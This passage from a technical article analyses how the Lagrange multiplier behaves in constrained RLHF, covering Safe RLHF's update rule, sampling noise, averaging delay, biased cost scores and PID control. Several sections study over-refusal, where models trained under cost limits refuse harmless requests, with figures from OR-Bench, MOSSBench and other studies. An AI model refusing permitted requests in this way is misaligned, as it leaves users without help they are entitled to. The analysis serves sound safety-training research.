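| 0.1 to 1 | 45 updates | about 450 updates |
| 1 to 5 | 200 updates | about 40 updates |

The same numbers apply in reverse if the average cost stays 2 below the limit. Safe RLHF's λ drops quickly from 5 to 1, then takes about 450 updates to reach 0.1. The paper's one training curve covers about 300 steps, so if λ fell to 0.1 during such a run, it could not return to 1 before the end with the average cost 2 above the limit. A model that became harmful again while λ was low would stay harmful for a long time.

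λ also never reaches zero. If the average cost stayed 2 below the limit from the start of round 1, λ would still be about 0.14 after 300 updates, whereas the additive rule would bring it to zero after 50. Complementary slackness requires λ\* = 0 for a limit that does not bind, so a short run with a slack limit keeps some unnecessary pressure on cost. On the other hand, the logarithm removes the need to reset negative values to zero.

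The approximate rule has a simple solution. Dividing by λ² and summing over updates gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_0} - \alpha\sum_{j<k} g_j .$$

Safe RLHF's multiplier is therefore still an integral controller and overshoots for the same reason, although the accumulated violation sets 1/λ instead of λ.

But the formula also shows a danger that the additive rule does not have. When the violations add up to 1/(αλ₀), the right-hand side reaches zero, which would make λ infinite. That total is 100 units of cost in round 1, 50 in round 2 and 25 in round 3. The exact update keeps λ finite, but λ still grows very rapidly near that point. If the average cost in round 3 stayed 3 above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to 4.2 in seven updates and pass 100 at the tenth. Whether the settings for rounds 2 and 3 were safe therefore depends on how far above the limit those rounds began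 and how quickly the policy responded. The paper includes no λ curve for either round.

A very high λ can also fall too far in a single update. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 3 below the limit, an update from λ = 50 subtracts 6 from ln λ and leaves λ at 0.12. Returning to 1 would take about 60 updates with the average cost 3 above the limit. The moving average makes such a drop less likely because the estimated violation passes gradually through small negative values first.

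The dependence on λ² also has the advantage of evening out the response considerably. In the frozen Llama model of Chittepu and colleagues, cost sensitivity fell about 130-fold between the lowest and highest ranges of λ. Multiplying each slope by the square of the λ in the middle of its range gives 0.03, 0.30 and 0.82, of which the lowest and highest differ by a factor of about 24. However, the log update overcorrects, so the response is now strongest at high λ.

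### Dividing the loss by 1 + λ

Dividing the whole objective by a positive number does not change which policy maximises it. Li and colleagues write the standard Lagrangian with a single KL penalty that is not multiplied by λ. Dividing that whole expression by 1 + λ would shrink the policy's gradients but leave the best policy for each λ unchanged. Safe Policy Optimization divides its combined advantage by the same factor. Its robots have no reference policy to stay close to, so the division again affects only the size of the gradients.

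In Safe RLHF the division does change the best policy, because the KL term appears in both the reward and the cost. The two copies add up, and the factor 1 + λ cancels:

$$\frac{(r+\beta k)-\lambda(c-\beta k)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda} + \beta k .$$

The KL penalty keeps its full weight β, while reward and cost share a total weight of one. At λ = 1 each gets half, and at λ = 4 reward gets 20% and cost 80%. Leaving aside the supervised loss, the best policy for a fixed λ is

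$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{(1+\lambda)\beta}\right).$$

The full answer (reward 5, cost 1) and the cautious answer (reward 2, cost −1) still tie at λ = 1.5, but the policy switches between them less abruptly. With β = 0.1, Safe RLHF's formula multiplies the starting odds of the full answer by 148 at λ = 1 and divides them by 28 at λ = 2. The standard formula multiplies them by about 22,000 at λ = 1 and divides them by the same factor at λ = 2.

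The weight on cost now has a ceiling as well. As λ grows without bound, the exponent approaches −c/β, whereas in the standard formula the cost term keeps growing until only the lowest-cost answers remain. If the cost limit is below the policy's average cost at this ceiling, no value of λ can meet it, and λ will rise indefinitely. At β = 0.1 the ceiling is high, since a cost difference of 2 changes the odds by a factor of e²⁰, about 500 million, but helpfulness has almost no weight there.

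If training converges, the final policy solves the original constrained problem with a heavier KL penalty, because the exponent at the final multiplier λ is the same as in the standard formula with a KL coefficient of (1 + λ)β. The penalty is twice as heavy if λ ends at 1 and five times as heavy if it ends at 4, so a tight cost limit also keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The two published versions of the paper give different sizes for the KL term. The first version gives the reward and the cost β/2 each. Dai and colleagues explain that they split the term evenly because they later normalise the two losses by 1 + λ. The conference version gives each the full β. After the division, the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second. Both versions list the same β of 0.1 and report the same fall in harmful answers, so presumably one of the formulas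 does not describe the actual runs. The difference affects stability because a lighter KL penalty damps the oscillation less.

### Cost sensitivity under the divided loss

Raising λ in Safe RLHF increases the weight on cost and also reduces the weight on reward. Differentiating the exponent shows both effects:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda} = -\frac{r+c}{(1+\lambda)^2} .$$

Following the same steps as for the standard formula gives the cost sensitivity

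$$s = \frac{1}{\beta(1+\lambda)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(c\mid x)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,c\mid x)\big],$$

where the variance and covariance are taken over the current policy's answers to each prompt. If they stay constant, the sensitivity falls as 1/(1 + λ)², so moving λ from 4 to 5 has much less effect than moving it from 0 to 1.

On prompts where the more helpful answers are also the more harmful ones, the covariance of reward and cost is positive, and reducing the weight on reward helps reduce cost. On prompts where the most helpful answers are also the safest, the covariance is negative, and reducing the weight on reward weakens the preference for those answers. For example, suppose one answer has reward 3 and cost −0.5 and the other has reward 0 and cost 0.5. The safe answer leads by 3 points at λ = 0 but only by 2 at λ = 1. At β = 0.1, the harmful answer is very rare with either lead,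 so the effect is negligible in this case. The standard guarantee is that a higher λ never raises the average cost of a fully adapted policy. With the divided loss, however, this guarantee fails if the average covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance of cost.

### How the two changes combine

In the linear lag model, the violation and the multiplier oscillate if 4ηs exceeds the policy response rate a, and simultaneous updates make the swings grow if ηs exceeds 1. Here η is αλ², so

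$$\eta s = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^{2}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(c\mid x)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,c\mid x)\big].$$

At high λ, the log update makes the multiplier more sensitive, while the division makes the policy less sensitive. If the variance and covariance are constant, the product of the two sensitivities levels off instead of growing as λ².

That assumption favours Safe RLHF. When β is small, a policy puts most of its probability on answers with nearly equal net scores r − λc. Among such answers, one extra unit of cost comes with about λ extra units of reward, so the covariance is close to λ times the variance. The sum is then (1 + λ) times the variance, which cancels one power of 1 + λ and leaves a factor of λ²/(1 + λ). The table compares the factors by which λ multiplies the loop's strength.

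| λ | Log update, standard objective | Safe RLHF, constant variance and covariance | Safe RLHF, answers nearly tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.69 | 4.17 |

As λ rises from 0.5 to 5, the loop's strength grows 100-fold without the division. With the division, it grows about 6-fold in the favourable case and 25-fold when the answers are nearly tied. A real set of prompts probably lies between these two cases, because the reference policy often prefers one answer so strongly that only a large difference in net score can offset it. The loop is weak at low λ in all three cases.

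The division has less effect on the policy response rate. In the idealised natural-gradient account, this rate, a, is the policy's step size times the KL coefficient in the loss. That coefficient is β at every λ because Safe RLHF includes the KL term in the cost as well as the reward. If the term appeared only in the reward, the division would reduce its weight to β/(1 + λ), so the policy would respond more slowly as λ rose and the oscillation would have less damping.

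In the two-answer example, if the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer, then at λ = 1.5 the variance is 1, the covariance is 1.5 and s is 4, compared with 10 under the standard formula. With α = 0.01, the dual step size is 0.0225 and 4ηs is 0.36, so λ oscillates if the policy closes less than 36% of the gap before the next dual update. With α = 0.04, as in rounds 2 and 3, 4ηs is 1.44. A policy cannot close more than the whole gap without overshooting on its own, so λ would oscillate however quickly the policy adapted. In both cases the swings would shrink, because ηs is well below 1. The scores are invented, but the example shows that dividing by 1 + λ reduces oscillation without ruling it out.

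The learning-rate schedule works against stability in round 1. Cosine decay reduces the policy's learning rate towards zero over the run, while the listed α is constant. The policy therefore slows down relative to the multiplier, but the convergence conditions of Tessler and colleagues require the opposite. Near the end the policy hardly changes, so an average cost that levels off there may only reflect the small learning rate.

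### Evidence from the published runs

The paper's only curve of λ comes from round 1, the round that produced Beaver-v1. It covers about 300 steps, with λ plotted from 0 to 6 and the moving average of cost from −6 to 2. Dai and colleagues use it to show that Safe RLHF lowers λ once the model meets the limit, which avoids optimising too hard for harmlessness. But any working dual update lowers λ when the cost is below the limit, so the drop fits both a run that settles and the first half of a repeating cycle. Only a run long enough for λ to rise a second time could distinguish the two, and a second rise within 300 steps is less likely because the log update recovers slowly from low values.

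The paper's main evidence that an adaptive multiplier helps is its comparison with seven fixed weights, but Safe RLHF's advantage may come partly from a heavier KL penalty. The paper defines the fixed-weight score as r − νc, where ν is the weight, without dividing by 1 + ν. If training used that score with an ordinary KL penalty of weight β, the penalty in the run with ν = 2 was one third as heavy, relative to the scores, as Safe RLHF's at λ = 2 under the conference version's formula. A fixed-weight run that also divided the score by 1 + ν would separate the effect of the penalty from that of adaptation, as would a run with the weight fixed at the adaptive run's final λ.

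The paper also does not compare different values of α, different starting values of λ, or the log update with the additive rule. Such tests would not have required an unusual amount of compute, as one round of training took between 10 and 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs. The paper does test the cost signal. Replacing the cost model's score with the output of a safety classifier made training much less effective at reducing harm. A cost model trained only on comparisons, without safety labels, classified just 55.4% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Its scores had no usable boundary between the two, so there was no natural place to set a cost limit. These tests show that the adaptive multiplier depends on a cost score with a meaningful zero point.

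After three rounds, the final model's Elo scores, which are calculated from pairwise preferences, were higher than Alpaca-7B's by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness according to human raters, and by 245 and 268 according to GPT-4. The share of harmful answers fell to 2.45%. But the researchers also changed the prompts, the reward and cost models, the reference policy, the cost limit, α and γ between rounds, and from the second round they added prompts from their own attacks on the model. The improvement is therefore evidence for the whole procedure, and it is unknown how much of it is due to the multiplier. The paper also doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests. Frequent refusals would be the clearest sign that λ had risen too high.

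Dai and colleagues also selected checkpoints by evaluating the model at several training steps in each run, using a small human evaluation and reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. Only models that seemed good enough went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and human raters. The researchers did this to stop before the policy began to exploit errors in the reward and cost models, and they applied the same procedure to every algorithm they compared, including those with fixed weights.

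Selecting checkpoints the same way for both methods makes the comparison fairer, but it may still favour the adaptive method. As λ moves, a single run passes through many trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the selection can pick the best of them. Checkpoints from a fixed-weight run differ mainly in how long they have trained. The reported results also come from selected checkpoints rather than the last iterate. A run in which λ kept oscillating could still contain a good checkpoint, so the low rate of harmful answers does not show that λ had settled.

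## Noisy cost estimates, delay and collapse into refusal

Researchers used simulated robots to develop most remedies for an oscillating multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, with making PPO with a Lagrange multiplier a popular baseline. Newer methods have also been developed in simulation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) validates its controller in simulated environments and leaves real-world systems to future work.

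Language model runs are much shorter than these robot runs, which often last thousands of updates. The published Safe RLHF curve covers about 300 updates, and in *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a vision-language model for only 80 steps. If λ cycled every 93 updates, as in the worked example of the lag model, 300 updates would hold about three cycles and 80 would hold less than one. A remedy that needs several cycles to settle may not do so before training ends.

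A robot also usually starts training with a random policy, but a pretrained language model can already produce both full answers and refusals, so training can quickly shift it from one to the other. A simulator assigns a cost at the moment of a collision, whereas Safe RLHF gives each answer a single cost score at the last token, so PPO's value function has to learn which earlier tokens led to the harm. This probably slows the policy's response, which weakens the damping. The simulator also counts collisions exactly, while a language model's cost comes from another network that can be wrong.

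### Sampling noise

Each dual update estimates the average cost from one batch of answers. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 4 and the batch contains 128 independent answers, the batch mean has a standard error of 4/√128, or about 0.35. Safe RLHF's settings imply 128 prompts per batch (16 on each of eight GPUs) with two answers each. Two answers to the same prompt tend to have similar costs, so the standard error would be between 0.25, the value for 256 independent answers, and 0.35.

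The standard deviation of the costs may be larger than 4. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) scored two Safe RLHF models with a published Safe RLHF cost model. One model's answers had an average cost of −12.50, with 90.58% at or below zero, and the other's had an average of −6.92, with 76.74% at or below zero. If the costs were normally distributed, both results would imply a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the standard error of the average over 128 answers would be 0.84.

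Noise of this size has a limited effect by itself, because λ adds up many measurements and their errors partly cancel. In the worked example (a = 0.05, s = 2, η = 0.05), a standard error of 0.35 makes λ vary around λ\* with a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with a first overshoot of 0.34 caused by the policy's lag. Raising η to 0.2 increases that standard deviation to 0.30, so noise is another reason to avoid a large dual step. Noise also keeps restarting small oscillations, so λ never settles completely.

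Smaller batches make the estimates noisier. Han used eight prompts per step with four answers each, and set separate limits for harmful and benign prompts. If batches matched the proportions of the training set, about three of the eight prompts were harmful, which leaves 12 answers for estimating the harm rate. With a yes-or-no score and a true rate of 10%, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, almost as large as the 10% limit. Han's scorer returns probabilities, which usually vary less and so reduce the error, but the similarity of answers to the same prompt increases it.

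*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) handles noise with a safety margin, adding a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost before comparing it with the limit. The multiple shrinks as the batch and the held-out test set grow. With the paper's scaling constants, a 90% confidence level, a standard deviation of 4, batches of 128 and 4,000 test prompts, the margin would be about 2 units of cost. Swings in cost smaller than this margin would stay within the original limit, but the model would be more cautious than the limit requires.

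The method then tests the finished model on held-out prompts and returns no model if the upper confidence bound on its average cost exceeds the limit. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed. In another experiment, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the method with the margin met all five. The paper acknowledges that one trial per limit is weak evidence. The final test helps prevent the release of a model from a bad point in the cycle but does not stop the cycle itself.

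### Delay from averaging

Safe RLHF and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), its extension to models that take images, smooth the cost estimate with a moving average. Averaging over the last W updates reduces independent noise by a factor of √W. However, the measurements in the window are between 0 and W − 1 updates old, so the average lags the current cost by about (W − 1)/2 updates. A window of 21 updates adds 10 updates of delay, or 39 degrees of phase in a 93-update cycle.

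Repeating the lag calculation with a moving average in the dual update shows how much the average reduces damping. The values of a, s and η are unchanged.

| Window W | Standard error of the averaged cost | Added delay (updates) | Phase in a 93-update cycle | Each half-swing relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0° | 34% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2 | 8° | 45% |
| 11 | 0.11 | 5 | 19° | 63% |
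| 21 | 0.08 | 10 | 39° | 95% |

With a window of 21, the oscillation barely decays, because the largest η at which the swings shrink falls from 0.5 to about 0.053, just above the value in use. The smoothing is also meant to reduce noise in λ, but over a long run it increases the random wandering of λ from 0.07 to about 0.25. The multiplier already averages the noise by accumulating it, so smoothing the input first helps little, while the weaker damping lets noise build up into larger swings.

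A short moving average is much safer than a long one. Han used an exponential moving average with a coefficient of 0.3. If that is the weight on the newest batch, the average cuts the noise by a factor of 2.4 and adds a delay of about 2.3 updates. Larger batches reduce noise without adding delay, measured in updates, but each update takes more computation.

### Changes in the prompt mix

The measured cost also depends on which prompts are in the batch. Suppose harmful prompts produce an average cost of 2 and harmless ones an average of −4. If half the prompts are harmful, the batch average is −1. If the harmful share rises to 60%, the average becomes −0.4, even though the policy has not changed. With a cost limit of −1, λ would start to rise.

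Random variation in the mix of training data from batch to batch is part of the sampling noise and averages out, but a lasting change in the mix acts like a change in the cost limit. With a sensitivity of 2, a shift of 0.6 in the measured cost moves λ\* by 0.3. Training data sorted by topic or difficulty could therefore make λ rise and fall even if the loop were perfectly damped.

Dai and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of prompts between rounds of Safe RLHF. In round 1, about 66% of the prompts were safety-related ones that the researchers classed as unsolved. Unsolved prompts and prompts from the researchers' own attacks together made up about 40% in round 2 and 28% in round 3. Both of these rounds had a cost limit of −3. With the invented costs above, the change in mix from round 2 to round 3 would lower the average cost by 0.7, making the limit easier to meet. The cost model also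 changed, so the limits were not strictly comparable anyway.

Han's separate limits largely remove this problem. The harm estimate averages only over harmful prompts, so adding benign prompts cannot lower it. A change in the kinds of harmful prompt would still affect it. The problem continues after training, since users may send a different mix of prompts from the training set. The guarantee of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues assumes that the mix stays the same.

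### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on the average cost allows very low costs on some prompts to offset harmful answers to others. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the second answer is harmful.

Another experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training against the average cost did not make the model safer. Counting only positive costs, so that very safe answers could not offset unsafe ones, reduced the number of unsafe answers.

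Because negative costs on harmless answers can offset positive costs on harmful ones, λ can fall to zero while harmful answers are still common. This offsetting can also cause over-refusal. While λ is positive, the policy gains as much from lowering the cost of a harmless answer from −5 to −7 as from lowering the cost of a harmful one from 2 to 0. If refusals get slightly lower cost scores than helpful replies to harmless questions, the easiest way to meet the limit may be to refuse some harmless questions and keep answering some harmful ones, and the average cost would still look satisfactory.

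### Biased cost scores

Random errors in individual scores mostly cancel in the average, but a consistent bias does not. If the cost model overstates the average cost by b, dual ascent settles where the measured average equals d, so the true average is d − b. Han proves this for any λ that settles above zero and below its upper bound. A cost model can rank answers perfectly and still have such a bias, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

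In Han's experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model scored the answers, and a second multiplier penalised refusals of benign prompts. On labelled training answers, the scorer's average refusal probability was 18%, whereas the true rate was 2%. The limit was 10%, so the policy would have needed a true refusal rate of −6% to meet it. The refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, even though a separate judge found over-refusal of only 2%. Damping the multiplier would not have fixed this steady climb, although it resembles the rising half of an oscillation.

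The pressure against refusing also undermined the harm limit. Correcting the scores with a few hundred labelled answers kept the refusal multiplier near zero and reduced the share of harmful answers on held-out prompts from 7.6% to 4.8%.

A cost model that overstates harm makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives examples of harmless answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scores as unsafe, apparently because they contain words such as "lockpick". A policy trained on such scores could refuse harmless questions even if λ had converged.

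### Why refusal is hard to leave

Once a model refuses nearly everything, lowering λ may have little effect for a long time. If a prompt has two possible answers, a full one with probability p and a refusal, the variance of the cost is p(1 − p) times the square of their cost difference. The sensitivity of the average cost to λ is this variance divided by β. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0196 at p = 0.02, a small reduction in λ changes the average cost about 13 times less at 2% compliance than at 50%.

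A larger reduction would still change the best policy. If the costs differ by 2 and β is 0.1, lowering λ by 0.2 is enough to move the best policy from 2% compliance to 50%. Getting the actual policy there is harder, because it learns only from the answers it samples. At 2% compliance, with two answers per prompt as in Safe RLHF, both are refusals 96% of the time.

GRPO depends even more on mixed results, since it learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all score the same. With four answers per prompt, 88% of groups contain both a full answer and a refusal at 50% compliance, but only 8% do at 2% compliance. For this reason, Han kept only the 130 of 598 candidate prompts for which four samples from the starting model included at least one harmful answer and one that was not. Prompts chosen this way can still stop being useful if the policy later gives the same kind of answer every time.

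Ordinary policy gradients also change the log-odds of the two answers at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so the policy response rate falls along with the cost sensitivity. The average cost stays below the limit and λ keeps falling. By the time full answers return, λ may be far below λ\*, which leads to the next harmful phase. If training stops before they return, the last iterate over-refuses.

The variance is just as small at 98% compliance, so a model that almost always complies is also slow to change. But the pressure toward cautious answers can be stronger than the pressure back toward full ones, because λ can keep rising until it overcomes almost any preference for full answers but cannot fall below zero. In the earlier example, the full answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 1, and the cautious answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. At λ = 5 the cautious answer leads by 7 points,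 while at λ = 0 the full answer leads by only 3. Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ removes this imbalance. The cautious answer's lead can then never exceed 2, and the full answer still leads by 3 at λ = 0.

### Measurements of over-refusal

Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.89 across models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Most models it compared were safer largely because they refused more prompts of both kinds. A high refusal rate is therefore common among safe models and is not by itself evidence of a problem with the multiplier.

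Han reports some of the few over-refusal figures for models trained under explicit cost limits. The figures come from 100 held-out benign queries in MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless image-and-text requests that look risky. Each row is an average over three training runs.

| Training | Final λ on harm | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | – | 8.9% | 1.3% |
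| Limits with uncorrected scores | 2.10 | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 1.92 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The safest model refused more benign queries than standard GRPO did, but the increase was fewer than three per hundred. On a larger set of 400 benign queries, its over-refusal rate was at most 2%. These runs did not collapse into refusal, but they were short, and their reward for benign prompts directly favoured useful answers over refusals, which Safe RLHF's cost limit does not do.

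Two of Han's runs nearly isolate the effect of λ's path, because λ had almost the same final value in both. In one, the multiplier on harm stayed fixed at 2, and in the other it adapted and ended at 2.09. Both models refused 4% of the benign queries, although the adaptive one gave fewer harmful answers (7.1% against 9.7%). This suggests that the path made little difference to over-refusal. But each result comes from a single run and 100 queries, and the adaptive multiplier settled without large swings, so the comparison provides little evidence about a multiplier that oscillates.

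Severe over-refusal also occurs without a multiplier. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on example answers in Hausa refused 40.5% of benign prompts, and that further training with DPO reduced this to 11%. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO had the opposite effect with one way of selecting the training pairs. Safety reached 100%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell as low as 51.82%. The choice of training data alone can evidently cause as much over-refusal as one might expect from an excessive λ.

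A refusal rate that changes from one checkpoint to the next could also reflect ordinary training noise. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) notes that results after reinforcement learning often vary widely, and averages its scores, including over-refusal on XSTest, over five checkpoints near the end of PPO training.

The clearest record of refusals changing together with a multiplier comes from a different technique, steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trains these vectors with a separate limit on refusals of benign prompts. Strengthening refusals of harmful prompts at first increased refusals of benign ones too, because the two partly share a mechanism. The multiplier on benign refusals then rose. Because its limit applied to over-refusal itself,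 this rise corrected the excess over about 150 steps, after which both multipliers in the run stabilised.

None of these studies shows that an oscillating λ causes over-refusal in constrained RLHF. A convincing test would keep the prompts, the cost model and the final λ the same, vary only the path of λ, and measure refusals of harmless prompts at regular intervals. If the path matters, refusals should rise and fall some time after λ does, and two runs that end at the same λ should produce models with different refusal rates.

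## PID control of the multiplier

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Dual ascent uses only the integral term, which is why λ overshoots. Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms and, to their knowledge, were the first to do so for a learned multiplier.

### The update rule

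The algorithm stores the integral I and the previous average cost J_prev, both starting at zero. After each batch it measures the average cost J, and before updating the policy it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta &= J - d \\
\partial &= \max(0,\; J - J_{\text{prev}}) \\
I &\leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta) \\
\lambda &= \max(0,\; K_P\Delta + K_I I + K_D\,\partial)
\end{aligned}$$

Δ is the constraint violation, written g elsewhere, and K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains. Each update ends by setting J_prev to J. The rule recalculates λ from scratch each time instead of adding to its old value. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to dual ascent with step size η = K_I.

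Suppose the limit is 0, the cost has risen from 1.5 to 2, I is 10, and the gains are K_P = 0.5, K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 1. The new I is 12, and λ is 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. If the next batch's average cost is −0.5, I falls to 11.5 and λ falls to −0.25 + 0.575 + 0, or about 0.33. Dual ascent with the same K_I would have lowered λ only from 0.6 to 0.575.

The rule clips three quantities at zero. It clips λ because a negative multiplier would reward harm. It clips the integral term I so that a negative sum accumulated while the model is safe can't offset later violations. It clips the derivative so that this term opposes increases in cost without slowing decreases.

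A noisy cost makes the proportional and derivative terms jump from batch to batch, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed both with exponential moving averages, using coefficients of 0.95 and 0.9. They also took the derivative over 15 iterations instead of one. They used the unsmoothed violation for the integral, which avoids the loss of damping that a moving average causes in plain dual ascent.

### How the proportional term adds damping

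In Platt and Barr's continuous-time equations, the proportional term adds K_P times the rate of change of g to the rate of change of λ:

$$\dot\lambda = \eta g + K_P\,\dot g, \qquad \dot g = \nabla g^{\top}\dot\theta .$$

Differentiating the policy equation and substituting this expression, as before, gives

$$\ddot\theta + \big(A + K_P \nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\dot\theta + \eta\, g\,\nabla g = 0 .$$

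The proportional term leaves the spring unchanged but adds a new part to the damping matrix. At velocity θ̇, this part drains energy at the rate K_P(∇gᵀθ̇)² = K_P ġ², which is never negative. It damps only movement that changes the average cost, so it does not help if the objective has negative curvature along the constraint surface, where the cost is constant. A quadratic penalty on the violation has a similar effect, which links PI control to the augmented Lagrangian.

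The linear lag model shows how large K_P must be. Let m be the difference between the integral part of λ and λ\*, so that the error in λ is m + K_P g. Then

$$g' = (1 - a - a s K_P)\,g - a s\,m, \qquad m' = m + \eta g,$$

and the factors by which each update multiplies the solutions are

$$z = 1 - \frac{a(1+sK_P)}{2} \pm \frac12\sqrt{a^2(1+sK_P)^2 - 4a\eta s}.$$

The proportional term makes the policy behave as if it responded 1 + sK_P times faster. The oscillation disappears when the expression under the root is no longer negative, which requires

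$$K_P \ge \frac{2\sqrt{\eta s/a}-1}{s}.$$

With a = 0.05, s = 2 and η = 0.05, the threshold is (2√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.91. The table shows the earlier run, which starts at the limit with λ = 0 and λ\* = 1, repeated with several gains.

| K_P | Peak violation | Furthest below the limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.91 | 0.54 | never below |
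| 2 | 0.35 | never below |

At K_P = 0.91, the violation peaks at update 14 and stays below 0.1 from update 56 onward. λ overshoots λ\* by less than half a percent. A gain of 2 lowers the peak further but slows the final convergence, so the violation stays above 0.1 until about update 71. Half the threshold gain is enough to remove most of the over-cautious phase.

The threshold depends on the cost sensitivity s, which varies widely during training, but setting K_P to η/a is enough for any s. With that value, the expression under the root becomes (a − ηs)², which cannot be negative. In the example, η/a is 1, only slightly above the threshold for s = 2. A developer could therefore choose K_P without knowing s, as long as they know the policy response rate a. They could estimate a by holding λ fixed at a new value and timing how fast the average cost settles.

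In the same equations, the derivative term adds inertia, so the cost changes more slowly. Stooke and colleagues show that this weakens both the spring and the existing friction, and they warn that the term may cause instability. Because the derivative in their algorithm is one-sided, it adds inertia only while the cost is rising.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The main comparisons covered four tasks: PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with limits of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. They trained the policies from random weights using PPO, with several gradient updates for each update of λ.

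Plain dual ascent oscillated or approached the limit slowly and overshot it in most of the environments. The researchers then compared K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1 over several orders of magnitude of K_I, averaging four runs per setting. They measured safety by adding up the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit over the whole run, without letting costs below the limit offset violations. The proportional term lowered this sum in all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. In DoggoGoal2, it reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and it achieved combinations of high return and low violation that dual ascent did not achieve at any K_I.

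K_I still mattered because, once training settles, the integral term alone must supply λ\*. As in dual ascent, violations must add up to at least λ\*/K_I for the integral term to reach λ\*. K_P does not change this minimum, which is 20 in the worked example. Plain dual ascent accumulates about 30 because its later oscillations add more violations, and setting K_P = 0.91 reduces the total to the minimum.

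Raising K_I lowers the minimum. In the experiments it also shrank the cost swings until they disappeared, but returns fell. In DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues compared K_I = 0.1 without a proportional term to K_I = 0.001 with and without one. They plotted λ/(1 + λ), the share of the policy gradient devoted to reducing cost. At K_I = 0.1 it jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations, so the robot alternated between learning only about reward and learning only about cost. PI control with the smaller K_I held λ fairly steady and let the robot improve its reward at every iteration.

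This agrees with the frictionless version of the lag model, in which a larger η shrinks the swings in cost but not in λ. The cost curve can therefore look flat while the multiplier is still oscillating, so a developer should plot both.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1, with and without a proportional term, and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. In two other tests, the researchers raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. With derivative control, the cost overshot the new limit less and rose to it gradually, which gives a person monitoring the training more time to intervene.

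The researchers tuned the gains by hand. A gain is measured in units of λ per unit of cost, so its value depends on the scale of both the reward and the cost. Multiplying all rewards by ten, for example, multiplies λ\* and the required gains by ten. The researchers also scaled costs by one tenth, which is another reason not to copy K_P = 1 into a language-model run.

### Windup

Windup occurs when a long violation makes the integral so large that it keeps λ high after the violation has ended. Suppose a model's cost stays 3 units above the limit for 100 updates because the policy responds slowly. With K_I = 0.05, the integral term reaches 15. If λ\* is 1, the model must then accumulate 280 units of cost below the limit before the integral term returns to λ\*. At 3 units below the limit per update, that takes about 93 updates, during which the model may refuse harmless requests.

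The proportional term becomes negative once the cost is below the limit, so it offsets some of the excess. With K_P = 0.91 and a cost 3 below the limit, it subtracts 2.7 from λ, which is too little to cancel an integral term of 15.

Windup can also happen while the cost is below the limit. If the cost stayed 2 below the limit for 100 updates and the integral I were not clipped, I would reach −200, and a later violation of 2 would have to last 100 updates before λ rose above zero. Stooke and colleagues prevent this by clipping I at zero, but their algorithm sets no upper limit on I.

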